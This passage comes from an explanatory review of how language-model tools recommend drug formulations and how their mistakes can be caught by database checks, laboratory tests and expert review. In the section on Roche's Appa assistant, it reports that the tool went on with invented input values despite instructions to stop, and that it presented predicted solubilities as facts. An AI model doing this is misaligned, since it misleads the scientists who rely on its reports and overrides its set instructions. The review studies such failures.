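Llama 2 had the best VELVET score, 4.03 (standard deviation 1.40). BioGPT came second with 4.7 (standard deviation 2.95), so the gap between them is small compared with the spread. BioGPT also ranked ahead of T5-XL, even though T5-XL's recipes were readable and added up to 100%. Okubena and colleagues see this as a sign of BioGPT's potential, if somebody can fix its language, but it looks more like a reason to doubt the score.

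Whichever description is right, VELVET measures closeness to past usage, which is a poor guide to compatibility. It doesn't take safety into account. In a general collection of tablet recipes, lactose would lie close to many amine drugs because companies use it so often. The printing data also include mixtures that were brittle or couldn't be extruded, and these failed recipes bring their ingredients closer together just as successful ones do. A real excipient missing from the data gets the same penalty as an invented one.

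Fine-tuning therefore reduced invented ingredients and impossible amounts, at least in the larger models. It may also have reduced conflicts between functions, since Llama 2 learned which kinds of excipient usually go together. It does not prevent reactions between ingredients or choices that are unsuitable for a route or a patient, because the training examples cover neither. It could make false support worse, because the training answers end with a statement about printability and a model learns to attach one to any recipe, including a bad one. The researchers did not make any of the generated recipes, so nobody knows how many would print.

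### Looking up facts and calculating properties

Retrieval supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to recall. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* reports that it has improved results on chemistry tasks such as reaction prediction by up to 17.4%. But the software must find the right passage and the model must use it properly, as *PharmAI*, a study of pharmacy question answering, points out. If a search about an amine drug returned a review calling lactose inert, the wrong advice to use lactose would be backed by a genuine reference.

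Lange, Komissarov and colleagues (2025) describe Appa, an assistant that the drug company Roche built on GPT-4o to help with preformulation. It combines retrieval with calculation. Given a compound's internal code, Appa can fetch the structure, search the company's database for measurements, and run machine-learning models that predict properties such as solubility and permeability (how well the drug passes through the gut wall). It then sorts the drug into one of the five classes of the Developability Classification System, which takes account of dose, solubility and permeability. Class I drugs dissolve and pass through the gut wall well, and class IV drugs do neither. It also suggests what to try next, such as smaller particles for a class IIa drug.

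To test Appa, Lange and colleagues took 500 drug-like molecules from a public database, gave each a random dose and melting point, and asked which of five classes it belonged to. Appa's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each class, was 0.895. GPT-4o, without the tools but with the relevant literature in its prompt, scored 0.156, below the 0.2 expected from random guessing.

However, the test favoured Appa. The researchers calculated the reference classes themselves, in what they call a purely theoretical exercise, and did not measure the molecules' solubility. The result shows that GPT-4o can use the tools in the right order, but not that the tools predict solubility correctly. Of four marketed drugs with published classes, Appa classified all four correctly and GPT-4o only griseofulvin. That is encouraging, although two of the four, paracetamol and aciclovir, are very well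 known.

One recorded conversation gives a good idea of what tools add. A user asked for the highest dose at which a compound called RO-3 would stay in class I. None of the tools answers that question directly, so Appa ran the classification for 1 mg and scaled up the result. The calculation amounts to

maximum dose = S × 500 mL,

where S is the drug's solubility in simulated intestinal fluid. Appa's predicted value of 0.0465 mg per millilitre gives 23 mg, which was its answer. The arithmetic is right, but the solubility is itself a prediction, made partly from a melting point that the user had told Appa to assume. If it were off by a factor of two, the answer would be 12 mg or 46 mg.

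Appa's explanation also described retrieving data for RO-1, a different compound, although the logged request was for RO-3. The mismatch may be an error the researchers made when disguising the compound names. In another conversation, Appa compared the solubility of two compounds without searching the database for measurements, and presented both predictions as facts.

Lange and colleagues report a more serious problem, which is that Appa can continue with an "invented" value when an input is missing instead of asking for the real one. Its standing instructions tell it to stop when this happens. An appendix describes such instructions as sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's admission that Appa can still invent values. The researchers are considering a version that asks the user to approve each tool before running it. Tools do not guarantee good answers in other areas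 of chemistry either. The announcement of NeurIPS's 2026 workshop *Agentic Systems for Molecular Sciences* cites an accuracy of only about 50% for tool-using agents that estimate the cost of chemicals.

A system like Appa mainly reduces false statements about properties, and it takes the dose into account when it suggests a type of formulation. But none of its listed tools checks whether a drug reacts with an excipient, whether two functions conflict or whether a patient can tolerate an ingredient. Roche could add a compatibility database, which would help with the drugs it contains, but somebody would first have to do compatibility experiments on any new drug.

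### Letting physics set the proportions

A language model can suggest ingredients and leave the amounts to a separate method. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Discovery under Imperfect Evaluators*, had a model propose two to five solvents from a list of 50, and a physics-based optimiser set the proportions. The mixtures are for making computer chips and must dissolve one form of a light-sensitive coating while leaving another intact. Finding solvents for a poorly soluble drug is a similar problem, although the safety requirements are very different.

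The optimiser describes each solvent by three numbers, its Hansen solubility parameters, which represent dispersion forces (d), polarity (p) and hydrogen bonding (h). A mixture's values are the averages of its solvents' values, weighted by volume. The distance between the mixture (1) and a material (2) is

R = √(4(d₁ − d₂)² + (p₁ − p₂)² + (h₁ − h₂)²),

and a shorter distance means that the material dissolves more easily. Dividing R by a radius specific to the material gives a ratio, which has to be below 1 for the coating that should dissolve and preferably above 1 for the coating that should stay. The optimiser adjusts the volumes step by step to improve both ratios. The way it represents the volumes forces them to be positive and to add up to 100%.

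When GPT-5.2 chose the proportions itself, it frequently broke the physical constraints. With the optimiser, every mixture met them. That did not make every mixture good, as the results for 15 of them show:

| Performance | Number of mixtures | Average score | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2 | 84.6 | 84.0–85.3 |
| Good | 8 | 78.5 | 74.7–80.5 |
| Suboptimal | 2 | 74.0 | 72.9–75.1 |
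| Poor | 3 | 84.4 | 83.0–86.3 |

The score gives equal weight to the physics and to a language model's rating of the mixture. A poor mixture received the highest score, and an excellent mixture and a poor one had the same two ratios (0.55 and 1.21) and the same score of 84. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the system should offer a varied set of candidates, not only the top scorers. Their method for doing so lowered the average score of the ten highest-scoring candidates from 86.5 to 81.2, but it found mixtures that the other versions had missed. One of these gave a sharper pattern than a commercial product in a preliminary test.

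An optimiser of this kind rules out impossible amounts, but it doesn't check for toxicity or chemical reactions, because Hansen parameters describe how substances mix. Safety in this system depended partly on lists of prohibited solvents in the prompts, but one prompt prohibits toluene and another allows it with a warning. A solubility calculation can't determine whether a solvent is safe. For example, diethylene glycol dissolves sulfanilamide well but is poisonous.

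Simulations based on physics can also test a model's advice about the process. Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, worked with the drug company AstraZeneca to connect GPT-4o to a simulator of crystallisation, the step that turns a dissolved drug into solid particles. In one task, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. GPT-4o on its own suggested cooling more slowly, at 3 °C an hour, to get larger crystals. The simulator produced larger crystals at 5.25 °C an hour than at 3 °C, so the combined system recommended cooling faster than 5.25 °C an hour, which was beyond the two rates it had compared. The team did not grow real crystals, so the study does not show which advice was better.

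Over five such tasks, the simulator confirmed 76% of the system's hypotheses. Two specialists gave the system an average of 4.1 out of 5 for correctness, compared with less than 3 without the simulator. Xia and colleagues also count a drop in vague expressions, from 57 to 14 per 1,000 words, as an improvement, but if the simulator is inaccurate, the system's wording has become more confident without its advice becoming more correct.

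### Feedback from the laboratory

The standard way to choose the next experiment is Bayesian optimisation, which needs no language model. A statistical model learns from the mixtures tested so far and calculates two numbers for each untested mixture x, a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule is to test the mixture with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ controls how much the uncertainty counts. With κ at 0.5, a mixture with a prediction of 66 and an uncertainty of 16 scores 74. It beats a mixture with a prediction of 70 and an uncertainty of 4, which scores 72. The riskier experiment may disappoint, but its result will teach the model more.

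Craig, Bannigan and colleagues presented an agent at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML that designs self-emulsifying mixtures, which a miniature automated laboratory then makes and tests (*Agentic Systems for Sample-Efficient Drug Formulation Design*). The laboratory tested 128 mixtures in just over a week, and the agent matched Bayesian optimisation with a quarter of the experiments.

The researchers also ran the agent without the experimental data. They calculated that the data increased the average amount of drug dissolved by 45%. A second batch was 33% better than the first, although nobody retrained the model in between. The model could evidently use new results without retraining, much as the best models used example cards in the earlier benchmark by Craig and colleagues.

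This is the best evidence so far that laboratory data add something that a model's general knowledge of chemistry lacks. However, it covers only how much drug dissolves, and a mixture that dissolves a drug well may still degrade it. The comparison with Bayesian optimisation also depends on how well the researchers set up that method. One of them, Christine Allen, is chief executive and co-founder of Intrepid Labs, according to *AI and Robotics Transform Drug Formulation*, a feature on an investor's website. Work from outside the company gives the advantage some support. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a language model also needed fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, though the task was to mix dyes.

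Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is already useful for finding formulations. In *Efficient discovery of new medicine formulations using a semi-self-driven robotic formulator*, Ros, Abdalla and colleagues (2025) used it to find liquids suitable for injection that dissolve curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. Five excipients, each at one of six levels from 0% to 5%, gave 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations. An entry-level robot made 96 varied mixtures, then five batches of 32 chosen by the algorithm. The researchers estimate that the system tests seven times as many mixtures in six days as a skilled formulator, with a quarter of the human time.

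Seven of the 256 mixtures appeared to dissolve more than 10 mg of curcumin per millilitre. When the researchers remade those seven by hand, only three still dissolved about that much. Some drop was predictable, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements favours mixtures that happened to measure high. The robot was also imprecise, since droplets stuck to its pipette tips and thick ingredients did not mix completely. Errors like these would also affect a language model that learns from such measurements.

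The 256 mixtures of Ros and colleagues can't be fairly compared with the 128 of Craig and colleagues, because the products were of different types. But the method without a language model has two advantages. It cannot invent an ingredient, because people choose the list, and it does not produce a persuasive explanation. However, it can't suggest an excipient that nobody put on the list. *A Novel Semi‐Automated Pipeline for Optimizing 3D‐Printed Drug Formulations* (Abdalla, Ferianc and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach to medicines for a laser-based 3D printer, where computational methods replaced much of the trial and error.

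A language model can also help without choosing the recipes. *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-codex wrote most of the software, while a statistical model proposed recipes for a patch of tiny frozen needles. The patch carries living cells into the skin, so the recipe has to protect the cells during freezing.

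Li and colleagues first trained the statistical model on 198 published recipes. It had some predictive value in tests on held-out recipes from the literature, but for the first 18 recipes tested in the laboratory, its predictions of cell survival were typically off by 41 percentage points, and its R² was −2.52. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a value below 0 means the predictions were worse than predicting the average every time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor laboratory performance to differences between the published studies in cells, freezing methods and reporting. They then gave each laboratory result far more weight than a published one, and by the last of ten rounds, with 106 results in total, the typical error had fallen to 7 points.

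The researchers had set the model to maximise cell survival, and its best recipe kept 95% of the cells alive, although they caution that part of this may reflect variation between batches. But most of the recipes that kept more than 70% alive did not form an intact patch, probably because the ingredients that protect cells also weaken the frozen needles. An agent that maximises solubility could fail in a similar way, for example by choosing a polysorbate or a polyethylene glycol whose peroxides later oxidise the drug.

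Faulty records can mislead a system too. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at 65°. The software recorded failed measurements as bad results, so two workable mixtures looked the same as one that could never work. The agent identified the recording error, concluded that the two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°, and recommended repeating some measurements before continuing. A standard optimiser would probably have kept avoiding the two workable mixtures.

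Laboratory feedback can correct wrong amounts and false predictions, and reveal conflicts between functions if the test covers both. It can reveal a chemical incompatibility only if somebody stores the mixture and tests it again. A laboratory that processes 128 mixtures in just over a week would probably have missed the slow-forming impurity in ADVANZ PHARMA's thyroid tablets. People still have to specify the route, the dose and the patient.

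## How can a bad recommendation be caught before and in the laboratory?

Several checks need only a calculator and public databases, and they can expose a bad recommendation within minutes. Laboratory tests take from under an hour to several years, and they should not replace the quick checks, because a formulation can print, dissolve and keep well and still be unfit to swallow. One example may be the printable mixture of 25% paracetamol, 60% HPMC, 10% methylparaben and 5% polyethylene glycol 8000 from the training data of Okubena and colleagues.

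### Names, totals and functions

The easiest check is to look up each ingredient in an official register. FDA's *Inactive Ingredients in Approved Drug Products Search* lists the excipients in FDA-approved medicines and can be searched with as few as three letters of a name. Many entries carry a UNII, a code that identifies one substance whatever name a supplier uses for it. A search should find nothing for BioGPT's "Hydroxypropyl cellulose acetate succinate". Legitimate ingredients can also look doubtful, because branded mixtures such as the tablet coating Opadry II have no UNII, and an excipient new to approved medicines has no entry.

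All four names in the paracetamol recipe pass, but the recipe does not give the grade of HPMC, so somebody has to ask for it. Checking names also cannot detect impurities. FDA's database leaves out contaminants, and "propylene glycol" is still the right name for a drum contaminated with diethylene glycol. A register entry can also give false reassurance. The methylparaben entry of NCATS, a US government research centre, mentions that the substance is on FDA's list of ingredients generally regarded as safe, but this does not make every amount safe.

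The percentages add up to 100, so the recipe passes the arithmetic check too. But converting them into doses shows that 500 mg of paracetamol requires 2 g of the mixture, which would make a very large tablet. An adult taking the usual maximum of 4 g of paracetamol a day would swallow 16 g of the mixture, including 9.6 g of HPMC and 1.6 g of methylparaben.

The next check is to write down what each ingredient is for. HPMC carries the drug, and polyethylene glycol softens the polymer. Methylparaben, normally a preservative, probably acts as a second plasticiser here. This check raises good questions but often can't settle them. Okubena and colleagues regard a missing lubricant as a sign of an unconventional mixture, but this recipe has none and still gave a good filament. The 60% HPMC is a better reason for doubt, because the polymer swells into a gel that may release a painkiller too slowly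 for someone with a headache, though this would be an advantage in a sustained-release product.

Software can take over part of this work. *An Interactive Constraint-Based Decision-Support Tool for Pharmaceutical Formulation Development* (Manteghi and Veas, 2026) describes a program that treats formulation as a series of linked choices and blocks combinations that break its rules. Five experts tried it on three drugs, each for adults and for children. Their choices converged on solid forms for adults and liquids for children, in a median time of under two minutes. The test was modest and concerned broad choices like these. Manteghi and Veas point out that the more detailed rules often belong to individual companies, which don't publish them.

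### How much methylparaben is too much?

A formulator can compare a recommended amount of an excipient with two limits in FDA's Inactive Ingredient Database. Maximum potency is the largest amount of the excipient in one unit, such as a tablet, of any approved product with the same route and dosage form. Maximum daily exposure is the amount per unit multiplied by the largest number of units that patients may take in a day. For example, 20 mg per unit and two units a day gives 40 mg (Solana-Sodeinde, 2026, *Using FDA's Inactive Ingredient Database (IID)*).

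An excipient's maximum potency and maximum daily exposure can come from different products, as FDA explains in its answers to common questions. Suppose one approved tablet contains 100 mg of an excipient and patients take one a day, while another contains 30 mg and patients take six. The maximum potency is then 100 mg and the maximum daily exposure is 180 mg. A model that used only the maximum potency might accept six of the 100 mg tablets a day, which would give 600 mg, more than three times the exposure from either product.

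Solana-Sodeinde lists other gaps in the database. It does not show how long patients took a product, who they were or what illness they had, so an amount that FDA accepted for a short course in adults could look acceptable in a child's daily syrup. It also leaves out nonprescription medicines that companies sell without individual approval under FDA's general rules, called monographs. These include many American paracetamol products.

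The date of the database also matters, since FDA updates it every quarter. FDA has removed the colorant Red No. 3 from it, and manufacturers have until January 2028 to take the colorant out of their medicines. A model trained mostly on older recipes could easily still recommend Red No. 3.

Methylparaben also has a toxicological limit. For medicines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the acceptable daily intake that EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, had set for food, which is up to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight for methylparaben and ethylparaben combined (*Reflection paper on the use of methyl- and propylparaben as excipients*, 2015). This is 700 mg a day for a person who weighs 70 kg and 500 mg for one who weighs 50 kg. At 4 g of paracetamol a day, the recipe delivers 1,600 mg of methylparaben, which is 2.3 times the limit at 70 kg and 3.2 times the limit at 50 kg. A person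 would have to weigh at least 160 kg to stay within the limit.

The result depends on the dose. One 500 mg tablet a day would contain 200 mg of methylparaben, which is within the limit for either person. The 70 kg person would reach the limit at 1.75 g of paracetamol a day. Software could do this calculation for every recipe a model proposes, but somebody has to supply the maximum daily dose.

Exceeding an acceptable daily intake does not necessarily poison a patient. The body breaks methylparaben down quickly, and EMA cites a study in which young male rats received about 1,000 mg per kilogram a day for eight weeks without effects on their reproductive organs. But EMA's reassurance about medicines covers products with up to 0.2% methylparaben, which corresponds to about 140 mg a day. The recipe contains 10%, which is 50 times that concentration. Under EMA's guidance, companies should also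 give a special justification for any preservative. A developer could try to defend 10% with new safety data, but choosing another plasticiser would be much easier.

The Mistral recipe with 15% methylparaben fails by far more, because paracetamol makes up only 5% of it. An adult would need 80 g of the mixture to get 4 g of paracetamol, and would swallow 12 g of methylparaben with it.

### Compatibility rules and the base rate

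*PharmDE* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks for chemical incompatibilities between ingredients. Users can search its 532 incompatibility records directly or look for drugs similar to a new one. The system then applies 60 rules to assess the risk for a single drug or a whole formulation. For example, a rule might warn of a Maillard reaction if the drug has a primary or secondary amine and the excipient is a reducing sugar. Rules like this can cover a drug that is absent from the records, and the user can see why a warning appeared, but the system's rules miss any reaction that no rule covers.

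*FormulationDE* (Jia, Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the expert system with a machine-learning model trained on 1,105 records, 579 of compatible pairs and 526 of incompatible ones. The model gives the probability that a pair is compatible and highlights the chemical groups that most influenced the prediction. In testing, its accuracy was 0.75.

How useful that is depends on how common incompatibilities are among the pairs that somebody checks. Assume that the tool detects 75% of incompatible pairs (its sensitivity) and clears 75% of compatible ones (its specificity), and that 10% of all pairs are incompatible. For 1,000 pairs, the results would be:

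| | Tool warns | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Compatible | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A warning is right in 75 of 300 cases, or 25%, and a clearance in 675 of 700, or about 96%. The 96% is only a modest improvement over calling every pair compatible, which would be right 90% of the time. The tool would also miss a quarter of the incompatible pairs.

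A false alarm is more likely for a whole recipe than for a single excipient. If the errors are independent, a recipe with five good excipients passes without a warning only 0.75⁵ of the time, or about 24%. A formulator who obeyed every warning would reject most good recipes. The probabilities are better used to decide which pairs to test first.

*Towards safer and efficient formulations* (Hang, Long and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 0.98 for another model, but this is not directly comparable with Jia and colleagues' result because the two datasets contain different shares of incompatible pairs. Hang and colleagues' model found 88% of the incompatible pairs, and 87% of its warnings were right. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that roughly 8% of the test pairs were incompatible, so a program that always answered "compatible" would score about 0.92. In Jia and colleagues'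 nearly balanced data, the same program would score only 0.52. The warnings from Hang and colleagues' model still look much more reliable than those from Jia and colleagues' model, at least for pairs like those in Hang and colleagues' data.

In *Merged in silico–in vitro validations of atenolol and amlodipine besylate*, Awasthi and Banerjee (2026) tested FormulationDE's predictions for two blood-pressure drugs in the laboratory. The tool did not include the two branded excipients they wanted to use, so they entered the main ingredient of each, lactose for Ludipress and mannitol for SmartEx. They then mixed equal weights of drug and branded excipient, added 10% water and kept the mixtures at 50 °C for three weeks.

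| Drug and excipient | Predicted probability of compatibility | Drug left after three weeks | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, Ludipress (93% lactose) | 0.91 | 69.7% | Incompatible |
| Atenolol, SmartEx (93% mannitol) | 0.82 | 81.8% | Compatible |
| Amlodipine, Ludipress | 0.10 | 59.3% | Incompatible |
| Amlodipine, SmartEx | 0.14 | 74.7% | Incompatible |

The newer machine-learning tool was most confident about atenolol and lactose, but that prediction failed. Awasthi and Banerjee attribute the favourable prediction to atenolol's lack of a primary amine, but atenolol does have a secondary amine, which can also react with lactose. In an earlier comparison by Awasthi and colleagues, PharmDE's older rules and a rival model, DEInteract, had both warned about this pair. DEInteract also warned against atenolol with mannitol, the only pair that passed the laboratory test, so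 a majority vote between such tools would not be a safe solution either.

For the paracetamol recipe, a compatibility check might flag a problem that matters little. *The controversies of parabens* (Petric et al., 2021) lists methylcellulose and hydroxypropyl cellulose, both close relatives of HPMC, among the substances with which parabens have shown incompatibilities. This could matter in a syrup if it weakened the preservative, but in a dry filament the methylparaben is not needed to kill microbes.

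### Tracing every citation

Tracing a citation takes longer than searching a database, because the reader has to find the article and then confirm that it supports the claim for the same drug, grade, amount and conditions.

An abstract is often not enough to check a recommendation. The abstract of Awasthi and Banerjee's paper gives FormulationDE's prediction that atenolol and lactose are compatible, but it reports the laboratory results for only three of the four mixtures and omits the failure of atenolol with Ludipress. A person or a model that read only the abstract could conclude that atenolol and lactose are compatible and cite a real paper in support.

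Numbers need checking against a second source, because confirming that an article exists does not reveal errors in it. Petric and colleagues give the usual concentration of methylparaben in oral solutions and suspensions as 0.015–0.02%, while EMA gives 0.015–0.2% for oral medicines. The upper figures differ by a single zero, so a typing error is a plausible explanation.

Citation tracing is a good way to catch citations that don't support a claim, but it can't verify a claim without a source. There may also be no published reports on a new drug, and their absence is only weak evidence of compatibility.

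### Asking again, or asking another model

One easy check is to ask a model the same question ten times. If it recommends a different filler each time, or its solubility figure changes with every answer, it is probably guessing. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the model is right. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, point out that a model can repeat a chemically impossible claim consistently and so pass this check.

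Using a second model as judge has a similar weakness. If two models each miss 20% of incompatibilities and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same incompatibility only 4% of the time. But if both learned from the same reviews that lactose is inert, they may share nearly all their mistakes, and the second model will catch almost nothing that the first missed. A judge from another developer, with access to a compatibility database, should do better than a copy of the same chatbot. Submitting the recipe as somebody else's work probably also helps, since models have shown more confidence in answers that appear to be their own.

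### Checking chemical claims by computation

Ordinary software can check some claims about molecules without asking a language model for its opinion. Cook and Masala tested this on descriptions of 451 antibacterial compounds by three small models: MolT5, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and TxGemma, which Google developed for drug research. Their program works as follows:

1. It reads the compound's SMILES string and builds a representation of the molecule.
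2. It extracts chemical claims from the model's description, such as "contains a hydroxyl group".
3. The free chemistry package RDKit searches the molecule for 21 kinds of functional group and calculates its rings and properties.
4. The program compares the two and marks each claim as verified or hallucinated. It also notes features that the description omitted.

Other parts of the program check the grammar and look up the technical terms in DrugBank, a database of medicines. The grammar score was a poor indicator of accuracy. Llama misidentified acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, as formaldehyde and got a perfect grammar score of 1.0, while TxGemma identified it correctly and scored about 0.81.

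The models did badly on numbers. Cook and Masala looked for values of logP, which measures how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water, in 37,884 descriptions per model. TxGemma gave a value in 94% of them, and its values differed from those calculated by RDKit by 2.6 on average. Because logP is a base-10 logarithm, that is roughly a 400-fold difference in the underlying ratio. RDKit's values are estimates too, but they are unlikely to be wrong by that much. A formulator should use the calculated value, or preferably a measured one, instead of the model's.

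The same method could catch the claim that fluoxetine is not an amine. Excipients are harder to check. The usual SMILES string for lactose shows the closed ring, so a program that searched it for an aldehyde would find none and might confirm that lactose can't take part in a Maillard reaction. Polymers such as HPMC and povidone have no single structure, since their chains vary in length and composition. Cook and Masala also warn that their program sometimes extracts claims incorrectly, and that these errors carry over into later steps.

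### Heating a few milligrams

A recipe that passes these checks is ready for the laboratory, where thermal analysis is usually the quickest test. In differential scanning calorimetry, a machine slowly heats a few milligrams of powder and records how much heat it absorbs. A pure crystalline drug gives a sharp peak where it melts. If the peak moves, broadens or disappears when an excipient is present, the drug and excipient may be interacting. Awasthi and Banerjee heated about 5 mg from 15 to 400 °C at 10 °C a minute, which takes less than 40 minutes.

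The results need careful interpretation. Atenolol melted at 153.2 °C alone, at 149.8 °C with SmartEx and at 149.6 °C with Ludipress. The drug's peak moved by almost the same amount with the excipient that passed as with the one that failed, so the researchers had to rely on changes in the lactose peaks to tell them apart. When amlodipine was mixed with SmartEx, the drug's peak near 204 °C disappeared and new peaks appeared above 260 °C, which the researchers took as a sign of new substances. Some of the drug may instead have dissolved in the mannitol in SmartEx, which melts first, at about 168 °C.

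Most tablets never get near the temperatures used in thermal analysis, so a reaction during the test may be irrelevant to storage. A printed medicine is different because the filament has to melt. For the paracetamol recipe, thermal analysis around the printing temperature would test conditions that the product is exposed to.

### Stressing the mixture

A more direct test, used on the mixtures of atenolol and amlodipine, measures how much drug is left after storage in heat and moisture. High-performance liquid chromatography separates the substances in a dissolved sample and measures each of them, so it can detect a reaction even if the powder stays white and dry.

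Whether a mixture passes depends on the limit the researchers choose. Awasthi and Banerjee required at least 75% of the drug to remain, so amlodipine with SmartEx failed by a third of a percentage point, while atenolol with SmartEx passed despite losing 18%. In FDA's fictional ersatzine application, at least 96.5% of the drug remained in every vial after three weeks at the same temperature. With a limit of 90%, all four of Awasthi and Banerjee's mixtures would have failed. They reported no figure for either drug stored alone under these conditions, so it is unclear how much of the loss the excipients caused.

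The proposed explanation for the incompatibility between atenolol and Ludipress, hydrogen bonding, is also doubtful. Hydrogen bonds are weak attractions between molecules that would normally break when the sample dissolves for the measurement, so they can't easily explain a 30% loss. A chemical reaction or a measurement problem is more likely. Finding reaction products would help to decide between the two, but chromatography does not always reveal them. In a separate test at stomach acidity, about a third of the amlodipine disappeared within four hours without any visible breakdown products.

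The test conditions matter as much as the limit. Mixing equal weights of drug and excipient with added water makes a reaction more likely, which helps find risks but exaggerates what happens in most tablets. Testing one excipient at a time can miss a reaction that needs three ingredients, such as fluoxetine hydrochloride, lactose and an alkaline lubricant. Awasthi and Banerjee recommend testing mixtures of several components.

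### From a dissolution test to a shelf life

A dissolution test on the finished product can reveal conflicts between ingredients' functions that the recipe alone does not show. It showed that the lornoxicam tablet Abdulkarim and colleagues made from ChatGPT's recipe released its drug too slowly. For the paracetamol recipe, it would show whether the gel holds the drug back for too long. The test takes a day at most, but developers have to repeat it on stored samples because a tablet can harden or absorb water in storage and then release its drug differently.

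Storage tests take the longest, and developers naturally want to shorten them with heat. The ratio of the reaction rates at 50 °C and 25 °C is

k₅₀/k₂₅ = exp[(Eₐ/R) × (1/298 − 1/323)],

where Eₐ is the activation energy, which determines how strongly a reaction responds to temperature, R is the gas constant, and 298 and 323 are the two temperatures in kelvin. The following figures show how much storage at 25 °C a three-week test at 50 °C represents:

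| Activation energy (kcal/mol) | Speed-up at 50 °C | Equivalent time at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.8 times | 14 weeks |
| 20 | 14 times | 41 weeks |
| 30 | 50 times | 2.9 years |
| 54.4 (aspirin with magnesium stearate) | 1,200 times | 70 years |

A three-week test can represent two years of storage only if the activation energy is at least 27 kcal/mol. Nobody knows the activation energy of a reaction that has not yet appeared, so a clean result after three weeks can't establish a two-year shelf life. Conversely, as the last row shows, a mixture that fails at 50 °C might keep well at room temperature.

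Twelve weeks at 40 °C, as in the ersatzine application, requires about the same activation energy to represent two years. This is one reason the fictional company also needs real-time data at 25 °C.

The calculation also assumes that the same reaction happens at both temperatures and proceeds steadily. Oxidation by a chain reaction may start slowly and then speed up, so a short test can end before the damage becomes measurable. Heat can also dry out a powder, which slows reactions that need water, or it can melt an ingredient. Polyethylene glycol 8000 melts at roughly 60 °C, so testing the paracetamol recipe above that temperature would no longer test the same solid.

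Long-term storage tests in the final package avoid these extrapolations, but they detect only what the analytical method can measure. For example, older methods missed the lactose impurity in ADVANZ PHARMA's thyroid tablets.

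## What should review by formulation experts look like?

The usual safeguard for AI advice is a "human in the loop", a person who approves the output before anyone acts on it. The phrase doesn't specify what that person should check or how often they will notice a mistake. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. A formulator who knows the Maillard reaction well could still approve lactose for a fluoxetine tablet if the recommendation is well written and cites a real article.

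Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on how well formulation scientists review advice from language models. The closest evidence, from doctors and pharmacists, suggests that an expert's approval is weak protection unless the review has some structure.

### Experts who received wrong advice

The most direct test took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received sound suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and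 the group with errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

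Citations may make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone. The physicians then saw an answer from the model Llama 4 Scout with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only 23 of 736 decisions changed from right to wrong.

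That looks reassuring, but most of the 736 decisions involved no wrong advice to resist. In 48 of them, the physician had started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one:

| Physician's rating of the citations | Decisions | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so wrong answers with convincing citations may have come from harder questions. Still, the physicians were often wrong even after reading the passages, a step many busy reviewers would skip.

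Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, though it is hard to say how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

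In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) seem to have found more resistance to wrong AI advice. When 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, wrong AI suggestions barely changed their accuracy. But without help, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

In the same project, members of the public did an easier task, telling moles from melanomas. Explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Both effects were larger than with any other kind of explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for a less experienced person the explanation may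 become part of the evidence. The same formulator can be in either position, because somebody with twenty years of experience in tablets may be close to a beginner with inhalers.

Working conditions also affect how well people review AI advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, while right advice led them to correct a mistaken one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

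### Who should give an opinion first?

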